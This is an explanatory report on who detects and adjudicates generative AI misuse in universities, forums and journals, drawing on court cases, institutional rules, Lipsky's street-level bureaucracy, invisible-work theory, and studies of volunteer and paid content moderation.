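# Who does the work of policing AI misuse inside institutions

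## What policing AI misuse involves and who is assigned to do it

Many universities, online communities and academic journals restrict the use of generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. AI misuse is any use that breaks such a rule, whether or not the rule is wise. An example is handing in generated text where a course bars it. Misuse is much narrower than use. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that 94 percent of UK undergraduates used generative AI for assessed work in 2026, while 12 percent put generated text straight into what they submitted, up from 3 percent in 2024. Some of that 12 percent may have had permission.

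A rule against AI is enforced only when someone reads a piece of work and suspects that AI was used. That person is usually a frontline worker, meaning whoever first handles the work, such as a teaching assistant, lecturer, volunteer moderator, software maintainer, editor or peer reviewer.

### One essay, from first doubt to court

On November 7, 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in an essay for a world civilization course. A tutor from the university's support program for students with autism and related conditions had helped him with it. Judge Randy Sue Marber later reviewed the case in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026) and described what followed almost day by day.

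Ten days after Newby submitted the essay, the professor gave it a zero. The two met on November 20, and the professor asked whether Newby had used Grammarly, a writing tool with generative features. Their accounts of his answer conflict. The professor wrote that Newby denied that AI had produced the essay but admitted to using Grammarly. According to court papers reported by Newsday, Newby maintained that a tutor had helped with the grammar. The professor filed a violation report with Adelphi's academic integrity officer the same day, citing a score of 100 percent from the AI-detection software Turnitin and writing that did not sound like Newby's. Newby objected in writing. His parents had run the essay through two other detection programs, and both had rated it as written by a human.

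On December 3 the officer sent Newby a notice that the professor had found him responsible. The officer ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or face a hold on his registration. The professor was surprised, and emailed Newby the next day to explain that he had expected the integrity office to weigh the file and reach its own decision. Instead, he wrote, the system seemed to treat a student as responsible unless the student contested the claim again. Newby appealed to the same officer, who refused two days later, writing that a group of faculty had found the evidence good enough.

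Newby sued, which cost his family six figures, and in January 2026 Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. In her view, the professor's email had undercut the accusation. Adelphi had also given Newby no chance to bring an adviser, the officer had ignored the two favorable detector results, and an appeal to the person who made the decision was not a real appeal. Marber did not rule on whether AI wrote the essay, because the court's task was only to decide whether the university had acted rationally and followed its own rules.

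The case involved seven separate jobs: noticing, gathering evidence, confronting the author, deciding, penalizing, recording, and hearing an appeal. At Adelphi they happened out of order, since Newby received the zero before the conversation, and nobody was clearly responsible for deciding. Most of these jobs fall under detection, which is noticing that a piece of work may involve AI misuse, or adjudication, which is deciding, on evidence, whether misuse occurred and what follows. Newby's professor had finished detection by November 17, 2024, but adjudication remained in dispute for another fourteen months.

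Cases that reach a court or a newspaper tend to be ones where something went wrong. For instance, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, October 2026) covers a Houston student who had an F for alleged AI use overturned on appeal. Findings that hold up attract less notice. One appears in *Case Summaries*, published by the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student complaints ombudsman for England and Wales. A student included AI material in a dissertation without referencing it or declaring it on the form provided, then admitted the use in a viva, an oral examination on the submitted work. A panel gave the dissertation zero, and the student's appeal and complaint to the ombudsman both failed.

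### Why there is rarely a source to point to

Before generative AI, a lecturer who suspected copying could often prove it. Text-matching software found the source, and anyone hearing the case could compare it with the essay. In *Detecting plagiarism of AI-generated text in student assessments*, a guide for Australia's higher education regulator, Curtis explains that this fails for AI because no one stores or publishes what a chatbot writes for one student, so the software has nothing to match.

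Many institutions have turned to detectors, software that uses the statistical and linguistic features of a text to estimate whether AI wrote it. Detectors can produce false positives, in which human work is judged to be AI-generated. Curtis gives the example of a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent and a class of 100 in which no one used AI. The detector will still flag about one essay, perhaps with a score of 80 or 90 percent, even though the probability that AI wrote it is zero. Detectors also struggle to separate permitted help from forbidden drafting. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Hua and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors flagged 38 to 80 percent of published abstracts that AI had only lightly edited.

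Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) argue in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that the deeper problem with AI detectors is that nobody can check their results. Researchers in a laboratory test know who wrote each text, but a lecturer marking essays does not, and so cannot tell a false positive from a correct flag. The usual ways of confirming a flag do not help much. Staff who look for stock phrases after a high score will find them, because people write them too. A second detector has the same faults as the first, and a student's earlier essays may differ from the flagged one for innocent reasons. Bassett and colleagues discount even confessions, because a frightened student may confess under pressure.

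Curtis is less strict and counts an admission as a clear signal of AI use, along with chatbot phrases left in the text and a student's inability to answer questions about the assignment. Curtis treats changes in style and odd references as only possible signals. The disagreement over confessions is smaller than it looks, because a confession is weak evidence about whether the software works but good evidence about the essay, provided the student gave it freely.

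An accuser can sometimes prove misconduct without showing that AI was used. Invented references are misconduct whether a person or an AI invented them, as both works point out. Similarly, a disciplinary panel at the University of Toronto could not establish how a student had obtained a text, but found misconduct because the student had plainly passed off someone else's work. The panel gave almost no weight to the fact that others in the course had used ChatGPT.

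Someone still has to check whether suspect references are real. In a Dutch case described in Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026), a student at the University of Groningen admitted that ChatGPT had introduced errors while reorganizing his reference list. Two university boards found fraud, partly because three sources cited in the main text were missing from the list, and the boards concluded that these were also fabricated. The judge looked up the three references in a search engine and found a real source for each.

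When there is no source to match the text against, the main evidence is often a conversation with the student. The standard of proof is usually only that misuse is more likely than not, but the conversation takes preparation. In *Hard Conversations*, a guide for lecturers at the University of Minnesota, Wood suggests fourteen prompts, from how the student found the sources to why the paper is structured as it is. Wood also warns that multilingual and neurodiverse students may explain themselves better on paper than aloud.

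Treating students fairly adds further tasks. Under OIA's *Casework note*, a university should put the allegation and the reasons for it in writing, share all the evidence, invite the student to submit notes and drafts, allow for the time that has passed since the student did the work, and explain why a lighter penalty would not be enough. The burden of proof stays with the university. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes a case in which a panel compared an autistic student's essay with earlier ones but did not share all of them with the student and gave too few reasons for its verdict. The ombudsman sent the case back, and the university found no misconduct at the second hearing. The student had a mark of zero in the meantime.

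### Who holds each step

Outside universities, the same jobs exist under other names. On sites such as Reddit, the company that owns the platform sets site-wide rules, while volunteers moderate each forum and may add their own rules, including bans on AI-written posts. In open-source software projects, maintainers decide which code contributions to accept. At a journal, an editor can reject a manuscript before it goes to reviewers (a desk rejection). Reviewers, normally unpaid academics, read the rest, and the publisher's staff screen submissions and investigate complaints. These arrangements are typical but vary between institutions.

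| Step | University | Online community | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Teaching assistant or lecturer who marks the work | Member who reports a post, or volunteer moderator | Editor, reviewer or publisher's screening staff |
| Gathering evidence | Lecturer, with the assistant's notes | Volunteer moderator | Editor, with the reviewers' comments |
| Confronting the author | Lecturer, sometimes the assistant | Volunteer moderator, by message | Editor |
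| Deciding | Lecturer, integrity officer or panel | Volunteer moderator; company staff for site-wide rules | Editor; publisher's staff advise on harder cases |
| Penalizing | Lecturer for a mark, panel for anything heavier | Moderator removes the post or bans the member; company closes the account | Editor rejects or retracts the paper |
| Recording | Lecturer reports, central office keeps the file | Moderator, in the platform's logs | Editor, in the submission system |
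| Hearing an appeal | Panel, then in some countries an ombudsman | Often the same moderators | Senior editor or publisher |

Universities have the most elaborate procedure of the three. Forum moderators often hear appeals against their own decisions, the arrangement Marber criticized at Adelphi. Courts are unlikely to intervene over a deleted post.

### What university rules ask of instructors and assistants

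North American universities call the lecturer in charge of a course the instructor, and their written rules generally reserve punishment for that person. At Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, for example, *Teaching Assistants / Tutor Markers* makes the instructor responsible for discipline and forbids assistants to assign any penalty. Assistants do much of the marking, though, so they are often the first to see a problem. They are to tell the instructor, keep their notes and discuss the matter with no one else. The university's *Student Academic Integrity Policy* (2009, last amended in March 2026) makes the registrar, an integrity coordinator, integrity advisors, department chairs and instructors, but not assistants, jointly responsible for the procedure.

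At Simon Fraser University, the instructor does a large share of the work, acting as investigator, first judge and, on appeal, something close to a prosecutor. According to the university's *Reporting*, the instructor writes to the student within two weeks of suspecting a violation, offers a meeting, hears the student's account, decides whether a violation is more than 50 percent likely, chooses a penalty up to an F on the assignment, and completes a five-step online report. Under the *Academic disciplinary process*, heavier penalties go up to the department chair or registrar and then to a university board. If the student disputes the facts, the *Academic Integrity FAQ* describes a live hearing at which the instructor presents the evidence, carries the burden of proof, and answers questions from both the panel and the student.

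An instructor who investigates and finds too little evidence marks the case as dropped on the online form, and the registrar receives no record. The university's statistics therefore don't include the time spent clearing that student.

Some universities have a central body decide misuse cases, but the instructor still gathers the evidence, meets the student and writes up the case. Harvard's Bok Center's *Guidance for Faculty on Addressing AI-Related Academic Integrity Issues* encourages instructors who still suspect misuse after meeting the student to refer the case to the Honor Council, with an account clear enough for members who do not know the field. The University of Rochester's *Addressing AI Misuse* offers a choice between a warning letter, a penalty set by the instructor and a hearing before a board, and asks for careful documentation in each case. At the University of Toronto Mississauga,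 every allegation must reach the dean's office, but the *Academic Discipline Procedures* require the instructor to meet the accused student first. Under a new policy, the University of Victoria is adding an integrity advisor to each academic unit, which it describes as a support role with no power to decide cases.

The rules for assistants vary more. Carnegie Mellon University's *Teaching Assistant Academic Integrity* requires any assistant who suspects cheating to raise it with the instructor, who alone starts formal action. At the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, the limit on assistants has a legal basis. The Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Student Academic Disciplinary Procedures* defines an instructor as the staff member with overall responsibility for a course and its grades. The instructor may impose a sanction only after offering to discuss the matter with the student. An assistant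 who only marks essays does not meet the definition of an instructor.

UW-Milwaukee's *Artificial Intelligence for Teaching Assistants* tells assistants to document their concerns, avoid accusing anyone at first, consult the supervising instructor, keep student work out of external AI tools and avoid detectors. They may talk to the student in private if the supervisor directs it. But the university's *AI and Academic Misconduct* recommends a private talk after consulting the instructor "or as circumstance may advise", so an assistant who reads both pages can't be certain whether that talk needs permission.

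The University of Minnesota gives assistants the largest formal role. Under its guidance, the instructor normally meets the student, decides whether dishonesty is more likely than not, and reports it. Wood adds that assistants can hold these conversations themselves, with some guidance, and can file the report if the instructor approves. The university's director of community standards prefers this when the assistant knows the case best. The instructor must still take part in any decision to penalize. Wood says the arrangement makes conversations feasible in large courses, lightens the instructor's load, and prepares assistants to teach. It also moves hours of work from the instructor to a lower-paid employee, and Wood does not discuss whether the assistant's contract covers them.

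The University of Toronto suggests that teaching assistants check in regularly with the instructor about AI and make sure that the form setting out their contracted hours includes time for these meetings. The university also rejects detection software and expects assistants to look for unauthorized AI use by traditional methods, but its advice on hours does not cover that work.

In distributed enforcement, many frontline workers each police their own share of the work, with little central staff behind them. Written rules establish who may punish a student under this arrangement. They give much less information about who actually reads student work, suspects misuse, checks for it and argues the case, or whether lecturers and assistants follow the procedure at all. They also don't show how much time, money and goodwill the policing takes, how often these separate judgments are right, or whether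 anyone else could do some of the work.

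## Why the checking falls to the nearest worker

Theories drawn from welfare offices, hospitals and accident law help explain why policing AI misuse falls to frontline workers and what happens to that work once it reaches them. These theories all predate generative AI.

### Habits that become policy

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and other public employees who deal with citizens face to face. In practice, they have wide discretion over whether and how to apply a rule. Lipsky argued that their decisions, routines and shortcuts in effect become the agency's policy. A city may ban public drunkenness, but the ban's effect on a given street depends on whom the officers there choose to arrest.

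Lipsky traced the shortcuts to working conditions. Resources fall short of the task, and demand grows to use up whatever is available. Goals are vague or conflicting, good performance is hard to measure, and clients usually have little choice about being there. Legal aid lawyers with 80 to 100 clients might be actively working on only a dozen cases. In one court, judges dealt with 72 percent of cases in a minute or less. People under this much pressure often can't stop to consider whether looking for more information is worth the time. A lecturer with 150 essays to mark in two weeks is in much the same position, and may half-suspect one essay but move on to the next.

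More rules do not necessarily help. Lipsky found that welfare regulations were so long and so often revised that staff could apply only the basic ones. Police officers could not arrest someone for every offense they saw. AI rules are shorter but can still conflict, as the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's two pages of advice do.

In Lipsky's account, managers want results that match the agency's goals, while frontline workers want to get through their caseload without threats and keep their independence. Managers often tolerate shortcuts that break official policy because the agency could not run without those shortcuts. If every lecturer at a large university reported every suspicion, the reports might swamp the integrity office. A dean therefore has some reason to overlook it when a lecturer quietly asks a student for a rewrite instead of filing a report.

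Lipsky's theory does not fit every case of AI misuse, since volunteer moderators and journal reviewers are not public employees and can quit more easily than a social worker can. Lipsky also compared public services to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane drew more cars until the traffic jam returned. That comparison may not hold for policing AI misuse, because people want roads and clinics but do not want misconduct hearings. Lipsky wrote that his analysis depends on working conditions, and that lawyers who took only four or five cases at a time would behave differently. His reasoning implies that lecturers will enforce the same AI policy differently in a seminar of 12 and a lecture course of 300.

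### Whether to narrow discretion

If frontline habits become policy, an institution may want to control them with tighter rules. Some British researchers argued that managers, procedures and computer systems had already taken away most of social workers' freedom to decide. Evans and Harris replied in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion* (2004) that this view confused what managers intended with what they achieved.

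They argued that more rules can create more discretion, because someone has to decide which rule applies. Suppose a person with mental health problems refuses to go into hospital. A social worker could treat this as a refusal of necessary treatment, under mental health law, or as a request for better services at home, under community care law. The choice of law largely settles what happens next. A lecturer who finds invented references in an essay similarly has to decide whether to treat them as AI misuse, fabrication or careless work.

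Evans and Harris argue that discretion can help a professional respond to an unusual case, but can also hide abuse of power or help senior people avoid blame. Vague policy leaves the hard decisions to frontline staff, and when a case goes badly, managers can blame the person who departed from procedure. Workers sometimes protect themselves by claiming that the rules leave them no choice. Responsibility was similarly unclear at Adelphi, where the professor and the integrity office each treated the decision as the other's.

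Taylor and Kelly (2006), in *Professionals, discretion and public sector reform in the UK*, found that managers had gained more control than this suggests. They distinguished three kinds of discretion, which concerned rules, how to carry out a task, and values such as fairness. Looking mainly at teachers and social workers, they concluded that about 25 years of reform had greatly reduced workers' power to make their own rules. But they doubted that clearer targets had freed workers from the dilemmas Lipsky described, and they asked whether the extra bureaucracy and loss of professional skill had outweighed the gains.

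The two papers are easier to reconcile for AI misuse than for social work, because rules can control some steps much better than others. A university can stop lecturers from setting penalties and check that they comply. It can also require them to send every allegation to the dean, as the University of Toronto Mississauga does. But the lecturer still decides whether a doubt about an essay becomes an allegation, and usually nobody else has read the essay.

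Even uniform records don't show that staff are following the rules. Evans and Harris discuss an audit of 307 social care cases in which staff had applied a scoring system very consistently. They point out that staff could have been consistently following the rules or consistently bending them to get help for clients. The same two explanations could apply to a department where every lecturer reports one case a year.

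### Work that nobody counts

Tighter rules also don't show how long the checking takes. Sociologists use the term "invisible work" for effort that others don't see or don't recognize as work. Star (2010), in *Dies ist kein Grenzobjekt*, a German translation of an essay, recalls meeting the term as a feminist activist, when it meant unpaid housework. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, extended it to paid jobs. They argued that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People recognize it through indicators such as sweat, a finished object or a change in the state of things, and the indicators that matter depend on the setting.

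Star and Strauss give the example of a convent that always has a waiting list of outsiders' requests for prayers. A nun too old to scrub floors, or even to leave her bed, can still shorten the list, so the convent counts her prayers as valuable work, though elsewhere she might seem to be doing nothing. Star and Strauss also describe how secretaries' talk can seem idle to a consultant who is cutting costs, although it helps their bosses communicate and speeds up unusual requests.

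Work can be invisible in several ways. Sometimes people see the result but not the worker, as with the domestic employees Star and Strauss discuss. Members of an online forum may likewise notice that it has few AI-written posts and never learn who removed the rest. In other jobs, people see the worker but group much of the work under a general heading. Everyone in a hospital sees the nurses, but much of what they do counts only as "care." Checking an essay for AI use can similarly count only as "marking."

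Star and Strauss also describe managers who make decisions about resources from numbers alone, without ever seeing the workplace. Suppose a university pays a teaching assistant for 20 minutes per essay. An hour spent looking up doubtful references does not add an essay to the count, so it looks like slow marking. The assistant must work unpaid, take the time from other students or skip the check. Lecturers' work on cases they drop also goes uncounted. At Simon Fraser University, a lecturer who investigated ten students and reported one would appear to have handled one case.

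Workers can try to make the work visible, as American nurses did. Researchers in Iowa drew up a classification of nursing interventions, with 336 entries in its first published version, so that hospitals could record work that medical files had left out. But a detailed record also lets managers watch nurses and limit their judgment. Lecturers who logged every hour spent on suspected AI use would have better grounds for asking for help, though the log would also show managers every suspicion the lecturers had not pursued.

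### When a lecturer reports

Lipsky's theory and the idea of invisible work suggest that frontline workers will report less than the rules require. A simple model shows how this can happen even when everyone agrees that misuse is bad. A worker reports a case when:

private benefit + sense of duty > cost in time + cost in conflict + risk of error

The private benefit might be fewer suspicious essays in the worker's own course next term. The risk of error is the chance that the suspicion is wrong multiplied by the harm a mistake would do to the worker. *Faculty as street-level bureaucrats* (2025), an interview study in the United Arab Emirates, cites an earlier study in which lecturers gave similar drawbacks as reasons for not reporting, including the burden of proof, workload, processing time and fear of backlash.

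The inequality leaves out deterrence because nearly all of its benefit goes to other people. In this example with invented numbers, a university has 400 lecturers, each with one suspected case this term. Each report discourages some students, which saves every other lecturer three minutes, or about 20 hours in total. Each suspicion has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and a mistake would take 20 hours of the lecturer's time.

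| One report | For the lecturer | For the university's staff as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | +1 | +1 |
| Sense of duty | +5 | Not counted |
| Deterrence for other lecturers | 0 | +20 |
| Time | −6 | −6 |
| Conflict | −3 | −3 |
| Risk of error | −2 | −2 |
| Balance | −5 | +10 |

The lecturer does not report, although the staff as a whole would gain 10 hours. If 80 of the 400 lecturers feel a much stronger duty, worth 12 hours, they report and the other 320 do not, so the staff miss out on 3,200 hours. Every lecturer would be better off if all of them reported, but each would do better still by being the only one who did not.

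Appeals to duty would have to raise it from 5 hours to over 10 before the other 320 took part. Shifting some of the burden works better in this example. If an integrity office handled four hours of the paperwork and two hours' worth of the conflict, each lecturer's burden would fall from 11 hours to 5, and all 400 would report, even if the office took just as long over the work as the lecturers had.

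The table leaves out the accused student, and including them could reverse the result. If a false accusation does an innocent student harm equivalent to 100 hours, a 10 percent chance of error adds 10 hours of expected harm to every report, which cancels the whole gain. So low reporting is a problem only when suspicions are fairly reliable. Otherwise, the burden on lecturers also protects innocent students, though crudely.

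A forum moderator, by contrast, can remove a post in seconds without a hearing, and a mistake mostly harms the person who wrote it. Under the same model, moderators should act on much weaker suspicions than lecturers do, so the greater danger on a forum is removing too much.

### Detection without proof

Whether a rule deters students depends partly on the punishment they can expect:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of proof × penalty

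Proof here means that a noticed case succeeds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that lecturers notice half of all AI-written essays, can prove one in five of the cases they notice, and give a zero for each proven case, a loss of 100 marks. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100, or 10 marks. A student with no scruples who expects AI to add 15 marks would use it. For copying from a published source, text-matching software might raise the chance of proof to 95 percent, which would make the expected penalty about 48 marks.

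In this example, the expected penalty is low mainly because lecturers can prove so few cases. Proving every case they noticed would raise it to 50 marks, while noticing every AI-written essay would raise it only to 20. Detectors may help lecturers notice more essays, but they add little proof if Bassett and colleagues are right that nobody can check whether a flag is correct. Lack of proof also reduces reporting, since a lecturer who expects to lose has less reason to spend hours on a case. If lecturers reported only one case in five, as in the earlier example, the expected penalty would fall from 10 marks to 2.

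Doubling a penalty may not raise the expected penalty, because heavier penalties often go to a higher body, which may ask for stronger evidence. If that halved the chance of proof, the expected penalty would stay the same.

Very light penalties can also fail to deter misuse. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, the legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed (1972) asked why the law punishes thieves instead of just charging them for what they took. One reason is that the police do not catch every thief. But they argued that the penalty should exceed the value of the goods even if the police caught every thief, because otherwise a thief could treat theft as a forced purchase. Similarly, a zero on an essay does not deter a student who would otherwise have handed in nothing.

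### Minutes to write, hours to check

Checking AI output for misuse also takes far longer than generating it, a gap called effort asymmetry. Suppose a student generates an essay in five minutes. The lecturer then spends 20 minutes rereading it, 30 minutes looking up ten references, 30 minutes talking to the student and 40 minutes writing up the case. That is two hours, or 24 times as long. These figures are also invented, but forum moderators and software maintainers complain of a similar imbalance.

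Since generative AI arrived, the main change has been in how long students spend writing. If the essay once took ten hours to write, the same two-hour check took a fifth as long. Writing time used to limit how much anyone could submit, but that limit has largely gone for people willing to submit generated work. Lipsky's crowded expressway fits better here than it did for misconduct hearings, because work that takes almost no effort to produce can fill up checking capacity.

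AI can shorten some of the checking too. If software looked up the references, the lecturer in the example would save 30 minutes, but checking would still take 18 times as long as generating the essay. The decision and the conversation with the student are harder to hand over to software, because the institution has to explain both if the student appeals.

### Who could prevent it most cheaply

If checking is such a burden on lecturers, someone else may be able to do it, or make it unnecessary, with less effort. Accident law has a test for cases where several people could have prevented the same accident. Calabresi and Melamed argued that efficiency favors putting the cost on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, a party lawyers call the "cheapest cost avoider." Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) asked who is in the best position to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of preventing it,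 and then to act on the answer. The aim is to avoid wasted effort, such as expensive precautions by the wrong party or the same precautions by two parties.

The nearest worker can notice possible misuse with less effort than a central office. A lecturer or assistant already has to read the essay, and knows the assignment and perhaps the student, so noticing something odd takes a few extra minutes. A central office would have to start from the beginning. Moderators and reviewers have the same advantage, although publishers and platform companies can see patterns across many journals or forums that no single volunteer can.

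The nearest worker is usually a poor choice for deciding cases. Suppose 200 lecturers each have one case a year and each spend three hours learning the procedure properly, for a total of 600 hours. Two specialist officers would need six hours between them to learn it, plus perhaps an hour per case for lecturers to hand over the file. Using the officers would save almost 400 hours a year, leaving aside which group would make fewer mistakes.

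The test is more awkward to apply to proof. Students can easily keep drafts and notes, while lecturers can hardly ever reconstruct how someone else wrote an essay, so it is clearly easier for students to provide the evidence. But the university carries the burden of proof, and a student who wrote honestly and threw the notes away has done nothing wrong unless the course required students to keep them. Asking for drafts in advance is much fairer than treating missing drafts as a sign of guilt.

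Students could prevent misuse most easily, by following the rule. Penalties are supposed to put the burden of prevention on them, but often don't because the proof is weak. Prevention may be next easiest for whoever sets the assessment, since one decision to replace an essay with a supervised exam affects the whole class, although an exam does not test the same skills. AI companies could in principle let universities search the text their systems had produced, but this would raise privacy problems and miss any text from a model that a student ran privately.

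Teaching assistants show why Calabresi and Hirschoff included the power to act in their test. Assistants can often notice misuse with the least effort, but most cannot redesign the assignment, change the AI policy or impose a penalty. They bear part of the burden of this arrangement but cannot choose a less burdensome one.

Institutions can also misjudge who can do the checking most cheaply if they look only at their own budgets. An assistant's hour costs a university less than a lecturer's, and a volunteer moderator's hour costs a platform company nothing, so the nearest worker often seems cheapest. Calabresi and Melamed considered costs to society as a whole, which include a moderator's time whether or not anyone pays for it.

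## What content moderation shows about unpaid and low-paid enforcement

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts on a website break its rules and removing them. Since the 1990s, platform companies have left much of this work to volunteers and low-paid contractors. This is one of the best-documented cases of companies handing enforcement to the people closest to the material.

### AOL's community leaders

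In the 1990s America Online (AOL), then a leading US internet provider, relied on volunteers called community leaders to run its chat rooms, message boards and download libraries. They reported rule-breaking and answered users' questions in return for free access to AOL, which was valuable when customers paid by the hour. PLANSPONSOR's *DOL Will Sit Out AOL Case* explains that complaints grew as access became cheaper.

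In the fall of 1996 AOL announced that it would charge the volunteers $5 a month. One of them, Brian Williams, organized a strike. He lost his role because of it, by his own account in InternetNews' *AOL Volunteers Sue For Back Wages*. In May 1999 Williams and another volunteer, Kelly Hallissey, sued AOL in federal court in New York for the minimum wage and overtime. A company spokeswoman replied in the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Volunteers Sue AOL* that the program followed industry practice and that community leaders were volunteers, not employees.

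The volunteers' best evidence was how closely AOL had managed them. According to Technologies of Politics and Control's *Aol Case*, a page of notes from a Harvard course, community leaders went through three months of training, filed timecards for their shifts and had to work at least four hours a week. The plaintiffs argued that this work was equivalent to an employee's and that the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main US wage law, required AOL to pay for it. The Labor Department looked into the program but stayed out of the lawsuit. AOL settled, for $15 million according to a later plaintiff's complaint quoted by Courthouse News, so no court decided whether the volunteers had been employees.

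The training and shifts that AOL needed to make its volunteers enforce the rules reliably also made them look like staff. A journal that required its unpaid reviewers to take a course on AI and check every reference would also make them look more like staff, although reviewers work far fewer hours than AOL's volunteers did.

### Civic labor and the Reddit blackout

Reddit gives its volunteer moderators more freedom than AOL did, and they choose their own hours. J. Nathan Matias, who interviewed them, called their work "civic labor." Earlier scholars had described moderation as free work for a company, participation in a community, or rule by a small clique, and Matias found that moderators thought of it in all of these ways. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the idea of civic labor as unpaid moderators shaping public discussion for millions of people while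 most of their contribution goes unseen.

Because the moderators were attached to their communities, they kept working for years with poor tools and little help from the company. On July 2, 2015, Reddit dismissed Victoria Taylor, who coordinated its popular question-and-answer sessions with public figures, without warning the moderators who depended on her. They closed their community to the public, and moderators of more than 2,200 communities joined them, many with older complaints about tools and communication. The protest cut off much of the site's traffic. Within days Reddit's chief executive, Ellen Pao, apologized, promised better tools and appointed a staff member to represent moderators inside the company.

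The concessions were real but did not resolve moderators' complaints. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) still described Reddit's tools as failing to support moderators. The tactic also no longer worked in June 2023, when moderators closed thousands of communities over new charges for access to Reddit's data. The company kept the charges and threatened to replace moderators who kept their communities shut.

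### Estimating the hours

Li and colleagues wanted to give moderators a figure to bargain with. Estimates based on publicly visible comment removals miss most of the work, but Reddit keeps a private log for each community that records who took which action and when. The researchers collected logs from 126 communities. Of these, 84 already published theirs through an automated account, 36 agreed to share them after the team wrote to 400 communities chosen at random, and six joined through moderators they had in common with those 36. Excluding automated accounts, the data covered over 800,000 actions by more than 900 people, over an average of 142 days per community.

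The logs record only when each action ended, so the researchers had to infer how long it took. If two actions by the same moderator came within 60 seconds of each other, the researchers counted the gap as the length of the second action. After a longer gap, they assumed that the moderator had left and come back, and gave the next action that moderator's median time for actions of its type. For example, if a moderator removes one comment at 9:00:00 and approves another at 9:00:25, the approval counts as 25 seconds. If the approval comes at 9:03:00 instead, it counts as the moderator's median approval time, perhaps 10 seconds, even if the moderator spent all three minutes reading the thread.

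The work was very unevenly divided. The median moderator in the sample spent 10 seconds a day on logged actions, and the mean was 68 seconds. The busiest tenth spent between 3 and 40 minutes a day and did 68 percent of the total.

To estimate the total for the whole site, the researchers used the 378 moderators in the sample who had recently posted at least one comment carrying an official moderator badge. They accounted for 97 percent of the logged actions. A regression related the time each of them spent per day to public figures such as their number of badged comments, the age of their account and the number of posts in their community. It allowed for differences between communities, including in how closely badged comments tracked time spent. A moderator with 1 percent more badged comments tended to spend about 0.8 percent more time. The researchers then applied the regression to all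 21,522 moderators who had recently posted a badged comment and estimated that they worked a total of 466 hours a day in 2020, or about 78 seconds each.

The yearly value follows from two multiplications:

466 hours × 365 days = 170,090 hours

170,090 hours × $20 = $3,401,800

The $20 is the median hourly rate that 31 US-based content moderators asked for on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The result, about $3.4 million, is 2.8 percent of Reddit's 2019 revenue of $120 million. This estimate depends heavily on the wage. At the $6 median for moderators in the Philippines, the same hours are worth about $1 million, and at the US mean of $26 they are worth $4.4 million. The number of hours is less uncertain. As a check, the researchers reweighted their sample to resemble all active moderators, which gave a range of 359 to 611 hours a day.

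The researchers call their estimate a floor for several reasons. The logs leave out replies to messages from users, debates among moderators on other services, and the time it takes to build automated tools, and the study could not include private communities. The 60-second rule also counts slow, careful decisions as if they were quick ones. Upwork's rates may be low too, if a few large buyers of such work can hold them down. The sample was not random, though, which could have pushed the estimate in either direction.

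*All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), a companion study by the same team, reports that removing comments, the most visible part of the job, may account for as little as 2 percent of human moderators' labor. In the logs, human moderators approved about 2,200 posts and comments a day and removed about 2,300. Approving a post leaves almost no public trace, and a lecturer's decision to clear a student likewise doesn't appear in the university's statistics.

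The total of 466 hours a day is surprisingly small for a site with 52 million daily users, as 59 people working eight hours every day could cover it. Automated accounts carried out 73 percent of the logged actions, and most of the volunteers did very little. Spreading enforcement over many people can therefore leave most of them with little work while a few do a lot. The estimate is less useful for AI misuse, because the logs leave out correspondence with the accused and debate over decisions, which are likely to take up most of the time in a disputed essay case.

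### Paid moderators and their lawsuits

Facebook, YouTube and other large platforms also pay people to moderate. Sarah Roberts, a scholar of information work, began interviewing some of them in 2010 and published the results in *Behind the Screen* (2019). Roberts found moderators working at technology companies, specialist firms and call centers and on piecework websites, in places as far apart as California and the Philippines. Many were low-paid, low-status contractors whose non-disclosure agreements made it hard to talk to anyone about what they had seen. Interviews like these show what the work was like but not how many moderators it harmed.

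In 2018 Selena Scola, a former contract moderator for Facebook in California, sued the company, saying the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2020 Facebook agreed, without a finding of fault, to pay $52 million to about 11,250 current and former moderators in the United States. That averages about $4,600 each before legal fees, but the settlement guaranteed only $1,000 per person and reserved larger sums for those with a diagnosis.

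Moderators in Kenya have been fighting since 2022 over whether Meta, Facebook's parent company, is responsible for them. Nothias gives the history in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Daniel Motaung, a South African, had worked in Nairobi for Sama, the outsourcing company that ran Meta's moderation center there. He sued both companies in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, union busting and inadequate mental health support. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* reports his claims that he earned about $2.20 an hour reviewing posts that included beheadings and child abuse, and that the job advertisements had not warned about this material. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate."

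In January 2023 Meta decided to close the Nairobi center, and more than 200 people lost their jobs. In March 183 moderators sued, alleging unfair dismissal and claiming that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Some told the Associated Press that they had watched horrific content for eight hours a day for $414 a month (ABC News, *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*). Besides money, the moderators wanted the right to join a union and the same mental health support that Meta gave staff at its California and Dublin offices, according to *Back to court* (2023) by Foxglove, a British nonprofit that backs them.

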